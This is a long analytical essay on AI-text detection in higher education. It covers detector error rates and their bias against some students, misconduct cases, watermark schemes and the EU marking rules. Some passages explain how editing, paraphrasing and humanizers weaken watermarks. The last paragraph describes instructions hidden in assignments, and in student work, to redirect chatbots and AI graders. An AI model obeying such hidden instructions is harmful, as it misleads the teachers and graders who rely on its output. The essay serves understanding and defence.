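Both 2023 results compare AI text with one human source. A university receives work from thousands of people and usually does not know how each one writes. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the TV inequality to each student separately. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, the detection rate cannot exceed 1% plus the TV between AI text and the work of the student whose writing most resembles it. If that TV is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI submissions, even if every other student's writing is very different from AI text.

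Most universities look at average rates instead, and a similar limit applies to those. Suppose 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, or at least 7.5% of all honest work.

Garland stresses that these inputs are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the high false positive rates in earlier studies. Results from newer detectors suggest that the 10% is much too high, at least for unedited AI text. If a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, the same formula implies that no more than about 0.6% of writers can be that close to AI output. The best commercial detectors have had similar error rates in independent tests. But at a university of 10,000, 0.6% would still be 60 students, and the detector would flag at least 85% of their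 honest essays.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that AI texts closely resemble one another while human texts vary widely. Its proposed detector is therefore trained to recognize AI writing and treats everything else as human. This avoids the need to describe all human writing, but it does not help a student whose natural style closely resembles AI writing.

The style of AI text also varies with the model and the prompt. The assignment affects how similar human and AI answers are. Garland expects them to be more similar in a 500-word summary of a set article, and most of them to be less similar in a personal reflection.

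### How large is the gap now?

Neither theorem gives the TV for current models, but detector tests provide a minimum, since TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors on the human passages or the AI passages from plain prompts, so TV was close to 1 for those texts, allowing for sampling error. It was at least about 0.9 for the imitations of particular authors, and 0.75 for the scientific ones. A TV of 0.2 is useful as an example but far too low for a page of ordinary chatbot prose.

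The minimum is much less informative when detectors fail. Pangram's results on the humanized abstracts in Karr's study imply only that TV was at least about 0.02. The true value could be close to that, in which case no detector would help, or it could be 0.8, in which case Pangram missed evidence that a better detector could use.

The theorems therefore do not justify either abandoning detectors or trusting them. Detection of long, unedited essays shows no sign of being close to a fundamental limit, and the remaining errors come mostly from flaws in the products and from the few people who write like a chatbot. For heavily edited work, nobody knows how much evidence of AI use is left. Very short answers are hard to classify even for an ideal detector, unless the AI's writing has some obvious pattern. A watermark could make AI text easier to distinguish from human text, but it requires the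 cooperation of the company that runs the model.

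## What does a flag prove about one student?

A misconduct panel reviewing a flagged essay needs to know the chance that AI wrote it. The panel can calculate this chance from the detector's two error rates and the base rate, using Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. The false positive rate alone isn't enough, because it covers only essays that students wrote.

### From an error rate to a single essay

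Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 2,000 of them. The detector catches 85% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. That makes 1,700 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 95.5% of the flags are right. In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F:

share of flags that are right = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The table keeps the base rate at 20% and changes the detector's performance:

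| Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1% | 1,700 | 80 | 95.5% |
| 4% | 1% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 4% | 0.01% | 80 | about 1 | 99% |
| 85% | 10% | 1,700 | 800 | 68% |

In the second row, students have disguised their AI text, and the detector catches about as little of it as Pangram and GPTZero caught of the humanized abstracts in Karr's study. It still flags the same 80 honest essays but loses nearly all of its correct flags. In the last row, the university also acts on "mixed" and lower-confidence results. Doing so raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold in the study by Isley and colleagues. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when mixed labels were included.

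The arithmetic is easier to follow as odds. Before the check, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 4. A flag multiplies them by D/F, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. In the first row the ratio is 85, so the odds become about 21 to 1. In the third row the detector misses 96% of the AI text, but the ratio is 400, so the odds become 100 to 1. A flag from a detector that catches very little AI text can therefore still be strong evidence, provided that the detector almost never flags human work.

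A university seldom knows any of these figures for its own students. The detection rate depends on how many of them disguise AI text. Estimates of the base rate often come from detectors. For example, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) discusses an estimate from Turnitin's detector, which found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions. Using that estimate to check the same detector would be circular.

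The university can, however, use the number of flags to work out the largest share that could be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, it should produce no more than about 100 false positives among 10,000 submissions, whatever the base rate. That would be at most about 6% of the flags if it flags 1,780 essays, but up to 63% if it flags only 160, as in the second row. This calculation requires a false positive rate that the university trusts, but not the other two figures.

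Washington State University's calculation lacks this number. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors from the university's vice provost, reports that Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments in the autumn of 2024. Davis estimates that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Turnitin wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them. Like Vanderbilt's earlier estimate, this is a maximum at that rate. Davis adds that other studies have found higher rates than the 1–2% Turnitin claims.

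The memo doesn't give the total number of flags, so nobody can tell from it how reliable a typical flag was. Turnitin later rated 19.4% of US submissions as mostly AI-written. If it had flagged the same share of the university's assessments, there would have been about 28,800 flags, and at most 5% would have been wrong. Each flag would then have been fairly strong evidence, but up to 1,500 honest pieces of work would still have come under suspicion in one term.

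Davis also reports that the university's hearing boards found students "not responsible" in 33% of AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because the accuser had submitted only a detector result as evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, so the 33% is not a false positive rate.

Some instructors objected to losing the detector. A post in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complains that the change came mid-semester without warning, and that instructors lack support in dealing with substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online and writing-heavy courses.

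### Errors that fall on particular students

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that second-language writers submit a tenth of the 10,000 essays, and that the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of their human work but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%. If both groups use AI equally often, the flags divide like this:

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
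|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 170 | 44 | 79% |
| Everyone else | 1,530 | 36 | 98% |

The second-language writers submitted a tenth of the essays but received more than half of the false accusations. A panel that relied on the overall figure of 95.5% would be far too confident that a flagged student in this group had cheated.

These rates are invented, but researchers have measured a much bigger gap. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. According to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, Chinese students wrote those essays, and the detectors accurately classified 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

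To find out why, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. After this AI editing, the essays' perplexity rose and the detectors' average false positive rate fell to 12%. This fits the explanation that the detectors were reacting to plain, predictable vocabulary, which people writing in a second language often use.

The study was an important warning in 2023, but its 61% figure doesn't apply to current products. GPTZero, for example, has since stopped using perplexity. The comparison was also weak because the two groups differed in age and task as well as in first language. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. That is a vendor's result about its own product, but Turnitin's detector no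 longer scores English texts that short. People still apply the 61% figure to current tools. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, uses it to argue that the tools British universities now use are more likely to flag international students than any other group.

A study at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, suggests that the bias is avoidable. Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 10,000 essays by real test-takers and 10,000 that ChatGPT had written for the same test. The best detector was almost 100% accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers, although the team could use perplexity as a feature. This is probably because the training data contained plenty of second-language writing correctly labeled as human. ETS had a big advantage because it knew the questions and had thousands of human answers to them, which is usually not true of a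 university that buys a general-purpose detector.

Later tests of other tools have again found differences between groups. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on scholarly abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines. However, results for DetectGPT and ZeroGPT are a poor guide to how the best current products perform. One of the two experiments also included human abstracts polished by an LLM, and whether flagging those is an error depends on whether the rules allow such polishing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) covers 13 detectors on second-language academic writing, but these are publicly available research tools, such as Binoculars and the old RoBERTa classifier, used without retraining.

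The best evidence on current commercial detectors is still the admissions study, in which Isley and colleagues saw no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants. This is reassuring but limited, because applicants to an American master's programme in public policy probably write better English than many first-year students abroad, and the study tested GPTZero and Pangram rather than the detector most universities have bought.

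Whether second-language writing is more predictable depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) measured entropy, which is closely related to perplexity, in Czech essays. Non-native writers' essays had higher entropy on average than native writers' essays, the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text would then tend to favour the non-native writers. A university therefore can't infer the size or direction of any bias in its detector from a study of another language or product.

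The evidence about neurodivergent students is thinner. Davis mentions higher false positive rates for them as a reason to drop Turnitin's detector, but gives no figure. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the earlier evidence on autistic writers as anecdotal, and notes that researchers had made claims about low perplexity in second-language writing but not in autistic writing. Individual cases prove that detectors sometimes flag autistic students' own work, but they can't show how often, because nobody counts the autistic students whose essays aren't flagged.

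Even two flags against the same student may not establish misconduct. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales, and its *AI and academic misconduct* describes a case in which a detector flagged two essays by a student with autism. The university agreed that the first was the student's own work but gave the second a zero. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the second essay and found no misconduct.

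Two flags on the same student are much stronger evidence than one if the detector's errors are random, because each flag then multiplies the odds by D/F. But if the detector keeps mistaking that student's style for AI writing, the second flag adds almost no evidence. The false positive rate for that student might be 50% instead of 1%, which would reduce the likelihood ratio from 85 to 1.7.

### Does it matter that nobody can verify a flag?

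Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that universities should not use detectors at all. Their main objection is that no one can verify the result in a real case. Vendors measure error rates on texts whose origin they know, but a teacher who submits a student's essay doesn't know its origin, and a person could have written any sentence that an LLM produces. Medical tests also have error rates, but doctors can often confirm a positive result with a different test. The human essays in the vendors' tests are also mostly old, and students who read AI text every day may have started to write like it.

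Universities usually reply that they combine the flag with other evidence. Bassett and colleagues reject the usual kinds. A marker who looks for "delve" and em dashes after seeing a flag is looking for the same features that may have misled the detector. They compare running the essay through more detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. A change from the student's earlier style could be progress, illness or an unfamiliar kind of assignment. Students may confess because they are frightened. Bassett and colleagues conclude that no combination of such evidence will ever show that misconduct is more likely than not, the standard of proof in many universities.

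Bassett and colleagues go too far when they infer that a flag can't meet the standard because nobody knows what share of papers AI wrote. They imagine a detector that catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 30% of the papers, 97.5% of the flags are right. If it wrote 10%, 90.9% are right, and if it wrote 1%, 47.6% are right. With this detector, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers. A university doesn't need to know the exact share to have good reason to think that it is higher than that for unsupervised essays.

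This reply is weaker when students disguise AI text. If the detector catches only 4% of AI-written papers, more than 20% of all papers must be AI-written before a flag is more likely right than wrong. These figures are also averages over all students, so they don't show how likely a flag is to be right for a student whose style resembles a chatbot's.

Comparing detectors to phrenology also goes too far, because phrenologists' diagnoses had no connection with the truth, while good detectors separate human and AI text very well in independent tests. But Bassett and colleagues are right that evidence adds little when it shares the detector's weaknesses. Two detectors with a likelihood ratio of 85 each would have a combined ratio of 7,225 if their errors were independent. Pangram and GPTZero agree well beyond chance, and some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes, so a panel shouldn't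 multiply their ratios.

Independent evidence can change the probability left by a flag. In the disguised case, where that probability is 50%, suppose the panel asks the student to explain the essay's argument. Suppose also that 60% of students who had AI write their essay can't do so, compared with 10% of those who wrote it themselves. A failure then multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability to 86%, while a good explanation lowers it to 31%. These figures are invented, and panels rarely have real ones, but the flag and the conversation together give the panel more information than either does alone.

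Bassett and colleagues say that students under investigation have a right to silence, but they accept that being unable to speak about one's own work is "strong evidence". Even this evidence may not be fully independent of the flag, since a student with weak English might write predictable prose and also struggle in an interview.

Verification also matters because hearing boards almost never learn whether they were right, so they can't work out their error rate or notice when their detector gets worse.

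Meeting the standard of proof may also not be enough to justify punishment. In the first example, every flag easily meets the "more likely than not" standard, yet a university that punished on flags alone would still punish the writers of 80 honest essays. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a detector result can't be the only evidence in a misconduct allegation. Such a rule protects students only if the other evidence could have cleared them.

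### What courts and regulators have decided

The best-known court case is about Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. A tutor from the university's support programme helped him with a history essay. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and his professor reported him. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which rated it as human-written.

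In January 2026 a state trial judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from his record. The ruling, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, has a limited scope. New York courts don't rehear a private university's disciplinary cases. They ask whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, and the judge found several faults:

- The professor had later emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby contest the finding. The judge held that this email undermined the charge.
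- Adelphi's rules promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one.
- The integrity officer did not consider the two contrary detector results.
- The same officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal.

The court's opinion contains no finding that Newby wrote his essay without AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found this. Justice Marber also did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy. According to Newsday, Adelphi had defended the software as reliable and said the professor also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of experience.

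Under the ruling, a university must also weigh detector results that favour the student. The parents had used Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and both gave scores of 0%. Those scores are weak evidence that a person wrote the essay, because the two detectors disagreed widely in an earlier test on student work, but the university still had to consider them.

The OIA's cases follow a similar pattern. Besides the autistic student's complaint, it upheld one from an international student whose university had not shown them any of its evidence before their viva (an oral examination). The student said the long delay since submission had affected their recall and they had believed Grammarly was allowed. The OIA criticised the university for relying on the viva alone and for never asking how the student had worked on the assignment.

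In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had mentioned only using Google to look up synonyms. The university also hadn't considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem presents this case as a predictable result of unreliable tools, but leaves out a separate finding of collusion. The OIA accepted that finding because someone else had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

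Not every student won. One had not declared AI help with a dissertation on the submission form, but told the examiners about it during a viva. The OIA found the university's procedure fair and the mark of zero proportionate. A fifth dispute, over an essay with fake references, ended in a settlement after the university admitted that its decision lacked detail. The student had supplied earlier drafts and what they said were the correct sources, and the OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it weighed them.

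None of these decisions bans detectors. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which should share detector reports with the student and weigh them against other evidence. The OIA also advises universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against students who are disabled or whose first language is not English. It chose the published cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities make wrong decisions. In *Sharing learning from complaints*, the OIA describes its AI caseload as "small but growing".

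*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's public broadcaster, cited internal documents from Australian Catholic University (ACU) that listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But documents Bergin obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

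Neither account gives the number of students wrongly accused, and it can't be worked out from referrals, which include students who did cheat, or from dismissals, which include cases the university couldn't prove. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get one. In *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), ACU announced a pilot without the indicator, starting on 17 March 2025.

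The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also acted against a detector company, Workado, which advertised its product as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the product was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, while claiming to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues*, the order is dated 28 August 2025 and Workado used to be called Content at Scale. Under that name, its detector came last in the 2023 comparison of 14 tools.

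The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy for detectors, and the 53% is of little use for judging how they perform on student essays, since it applies to kinds of text the model had not been trained on. Universities can still learn from the case that a single accuracy figure is not enough. If 98% of the test texts were human, a product that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

### How honest students protect themselves

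Students know that detectors make mistakes, and many worry about it. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, a representative of the study-support company Studiosity cites a 2026 YouGov survey in which 75% of students who use AI felt stressed about false accusations; the figure was 81% among international students. Studiosity commissioned the survey and sells an alternative to detection. The 75% may also include some students who had cheated.

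Some students run their work through an AI detector before they submit it. At Washington State, instructors could see Turnitin's AI scores but students could not, which Davis lists among the reasons for cancelling. Students who can't see the scores have to use another detector, which may give a different result. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* warns that many free detectors claim to find AI in wholly human work to sell the student a humanizer. It adds that the university's own detector often picks up the humanized text. A student who wrote every word can therefore create real evidence of AI use by humanizing the essay to avoid a false accusation. Uploading the essay can also lead to a misconduct investigation, because some of these sites may sell it to other students.

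Others change how they write. Bassett and colleagues expect students to avoid words on published lists of AI phrases and to choose rigid, uncontroversial structures that seem safe. There is little evidence on how common this is, and it may not work, since formulaic prose is among the features detectors associate with AI. Students still have an incentive to try it. If a student replaces the right word with a worse one because chatbots often use the right one, the marker sees less of what that student can do. Honest writers in the TOEFL experiment would even have reduced their risk of being flagged by letting ChatGPT choose their vocabulary.

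An accusation can do lasting damage to a student's confidence. Bergin (2025), in *Over a Dozen Universities Using AI to Catch AI in Cheating Cases*, interviewed a student called Beth, who said the University of Melbourne had twice wrongly accused her. The first time, she accepted a four-mark deduction because she was too scared to keep arguing. The second time, she said, the university wanted her to rewrite the whole essay to avoid a formal finding. She left her honours degree instead and spent six months doubting her intelligence and her writing. The university did not comment on whether it encourages students to admit wrongdoing.

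Beth's account gives only her side, but it supports Bassett's warning about confessions. An innocent student may accept a small penalty when contesting the charge would be harder. If the university then records the case as a confirmed breach, its statistics will make the detector look more accurate than it is.

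## Can AI text be marked so that it is recognisable later?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's word choices so that someone can recognise the text later. Readers can't see the pattern because the word choices are ordinary. Detectors rely on style, so they can mistake an honest student's writing for a chatbot's. A watermark depends on a secret key rather than on anything a human writer might do by habit.

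### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses the secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. A fixed share, γ, goes on the green list. The split changes at every step, so a word can be green in one sentence and red in the next.

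The software then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before that conversion, the software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of each green token. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each, and only "grey" is green. The bonus raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9%, the bonus for the alternatives only lowers that to about 99.3%. The text therefore still makes sense, but predictable passages are barely marked.

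Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. For G green tokens among T, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. If γ is 0.5 and 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million texts written without the key would contain that many green tokens.

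The result depends on both the strength of the pattern and the length of the text:

| Share of green tokens (γ = 0.5) | z for 50 tokens | z for 200 tokens | z for 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

With a threshold of z > 4, the false positive rate is 3 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could calculate this rate because the randomness comes from the key, whereas a detector vendor has to estimate its rate from sample essays and hope it holds for other students. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens at a rate close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, whether they write plainly, formally or in a second language. The bias that Liang and colleagues found against TOEFL essays should therefore not arise.

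The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so a checker must avoid counting a repeated phrase many times. It also applies only to text that the watermarked model had no part in writing. An essay that quotes a chatbot at length can contain a real watermark, even if the student wrote the rest and cited the quotation properly.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list bonus makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text mostly avoids this by using the key only to make choices that would otherwise be random. The company announced it in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), and Dathathri and colleagues published the method in *Nature* later that year.

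The software derives a seed from the key and, generally, the previous four tokens. The seed assigns every word in the vocabulary a random-looking value for each round of a knockout tournament. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the rounds: a tournament with L rounds starts with 2ᴸ candidates, the software pairs them, and the candidate with the higher value wins each match. A two-round tournament for the weather sentence might go like this:

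1. The software draws four candidates according to the model's own probabilities: "overcast", "grey", "wet" and "overcast" again. Likelier words can enter more than once.
2. In the first round, "overcast" has the value 0.3, "grey" 0.8 and "wet" 0.6. "Grey" beats one "overcast" and "wet" beats the other.
3. The second round has new values, 0.2 for "grey" and 0.7 for "wet", so the model writes "wet".

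Before anyone knows the values, all four candidates have the same chance of winning, so averaged over many seeds, each word appears about as often as it would without the tournament. But the winning words tend to have high values, and a checker with the key can recompute those values and average them over the whole text. The check doesn't require running the language model, according to *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026). If all the candidates are the same word, the tournament changes nothing and leaves no mark.

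Google tested the system on about 20 million live Gemini responses, and *Watermarking* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss of quality in users' feedback. This is good evidence that marking doesn't make a chatbot noticeably worse, but the feedback doesn't measure how often a checker would recognise the text after a student had edited it.

The calculated false positive rate also depends on how the checker turns the values into a verdict. SynthID-Text's original design includes a classifier trained on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects the classifier in favour of a z-score, partly because its results depend on its training texts and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. A university that gains access to a watermark checker should therefore ask which method it uses.

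### OpenAI's delay

In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system for watermarking ChatGPT text had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over whether to release it, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector*, a spokesperson said the tool could particularly affect non-native English speakers and would probably have effects beyond OpenAI. The first concern makes sense even if the watermark doesn't falsely flag these writers more often than others, because they may rely on ChatGPT more for help with their English. The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective, but only with enough text, and that figure is hard to interpret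 without a false positive rate.

A company also risks losing users if it marks its text and its competitors don't. The EU has since reduced that risk by making marking legally required.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that providers must mark certain AI-generated content, including text, or otherwise make it detectable by machine. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the EU market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply under an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

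The Act does not prescribe a marking method. A code of practice sets out practical steps for complying, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The code has around 190 signatories, according to Anthropic. The Commission also published guidelines on 20 July, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

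Organisations that use AI systems have separate duties to label deepfakes and some text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) mentions an exception for content that has undergone human review or editorial control. A student who hands an essay to a lecturer isn't publishing it to inform the public, so Article 50 doesn't seem to require a label. The student may still have to declare AI help under the university's rules.

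The marking duty also exempts providers when their system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied, though they may still mark the output. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Anthropic's watermark can appear in text that its Claude models only proofread.

Anthropic's explanation, published the next day, makes this less alarming for students who use Claude only for small corrections. The watermark can exist only in words that Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English will submit text with a full watermark, even though the argument and evidence are the student's own.

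### Who marks text, and who can check it

Three of the largest chatbot companies now mark at least some text. Search Engine Journal reports that Google uses SynthID for text from the Gemini app and website. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all its current models as marked, wherever they are used.

OpenAI followed in October 2026 with a method called textGrain. Within weeks, OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU, according to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026). Most students in Britain and the United States therefore probably still get unmarked text from ChatGPT. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in from anywhere.

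A watermark helps a university only if the university can check for it. Anthropic's checker is in private preview, and educational organisations are among those that can apply to use it. OpenAI is starting with access for researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson proposed the approach behind SynthID-Text in 2022, while at the company. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he was "gratified" by the EU law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective checking tools.

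Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes an attempt to do so with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. In the test, the model repeatedly writes a number followed by one of four fruits. If the preceding digits help determine the watermark's seed, each number should make the model more likely to choose particular fruits.

A published version of this test found nothing in ten configurations. In a redesigned version, Fable's chance of choosing the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 between numbers, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another company also varied by 0.59. One of the two Claude models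 later developed a similar pattern after Anthropic began to mark it, which favoured the explanation that the watermark was real.

In a misconduct case, an accused student can't repeat the watermark check without the company's help. Even if the false positive rate can be calculated in theory, relying on it means trusting the company's software. A fair hearing would need at least the score, the threshold and the length of the text tested.

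### How marks weaken or go missing

Short answers contain too few word choices to carry a reliable mark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU code discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, with major providers. Many quiz answers are shorter than that. Computer code, calculations and factual statements also carry less of a mark, since changing a word could make them wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia".

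OpenAI's checker catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed, according to company figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The drop is steep partly because, in schemes that use the preceding words as a seed, changing a word also disrupts the check on the words that follow. The 200-token passages also contained little more evidence than the checker needed to detect them.

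Editing reduces the detection rate more than it reduces the reliability of a positive result. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 2,000 of 10,000 such passages. Before editing, the checker would make 1,600 correct matches and 80 wrong ones, so 95% of its matches would be correct. After editing, it would make 340 correct matches and still 80 wrong ones, so 81% would be correct. A missing mark would be almost no evidence that a student wrote the passage.

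Longer essays can retain more evidence of a watermark. *Reliability of Watermarks for LLMs* (2023) found that when people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the watermark became detectable after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The study used a different watermark and different editing, so its result doesn't show how textGrain would perform on a 2,000-word essay, and neither does the 17% figure.

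Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the reasons Claude's text may have no detectable mark. Humanizers make such changes automatically. A watermark makes AI text easier to distinguish from human text only while enough of the marked wording survives, so the theoretical limits on telling the two apart still matter.

Models with downloadable weights are harder to watermark. Anyone who runs one on their own computer controls how it picks words, so no company can ensure that the text is marked. Commercial hosts of these models can add watermarks, but each host may use a different key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies offering the same open model, each with its own key. A teacher with a suspicious text would have to consult 100 checkers.

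Even a single website that ran all 100 checks would have a problem with false positives. If each key had a false positive rate of 1%, a human essay would have a 63% chance of matching at least one. At 3 in 100,000 per key, the chance would be 0.3%. Universities would therefore need a much stricter threshold for a combined check, and would then miss more marked texts that are short or edited.

Students can avoid watermarks by choosing a chatbot from a company that doesn't use them, and no detection threshold can fix this. Researchers have also studied ways to learn a watermark's pattern without inside access, which could let someone forge it in text the model didn't write. A watermark in an essay is still strong evidence that the company's model was involved, but it isn't absolute proof.

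A mark also doesn't show what the model did. Anthropic states that its check can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The Monash Lens article *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* raises the concern that people will treat watermarks as a sign of wrongdoing while technically skilled users escape suspicion more easily. Both outcomes seem likely if a university treats the result as proof of misconduct. A mark is direct evidence of a breach if a course bans all AI writing, but it shows very little if the course permits translation or heavy editing.

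### Searching a company's stored outputs

A company could also recognise its text without changing the wording. Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI companies store everything their models write and let others search the collection. The search compares meaning as well as wording, so a paraphrased essay may still match the original output. In their test with 15 million stored texts, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly matched 1% of human texts.

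Coursework would be a harder test. Hundreds of students may answer the same question using the same set readings, and some will ask a chatbot about it. An honest essay could then resemble a stored answer because both cover the standard points. Such coincidences become more likely as the company stores more answers. A stored match might also be a student's own draft that the chatbot had polished, and the company could not tell without examining the student's side of the conversation.

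That would increase the privacy risk further. The company would have to keep its responses to people who asked about an illness, a divorce or a legal problem, even after those people had deleted them. Outsiders could also use the search to test whether somebody had discussed a particular subject, so the company would need to restrict who could search and how much each result revealed. Watermarking doesn't require an archive of responses, but neither method covers models that students run themselves.

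### Hidden instructions in assignments

Some teachers mark AI text themselves by hiding an instruction in the assignment in tiny or white type, for example a request to mention *Frankenstein* in an essay on the causes of the First World War. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot copies the hidden instruction too. If the chatbot follows it and the student doesn't read the answer carefully, the submitted essay will mention the novel. Students can also hide instructions in their work to influence AI graders.

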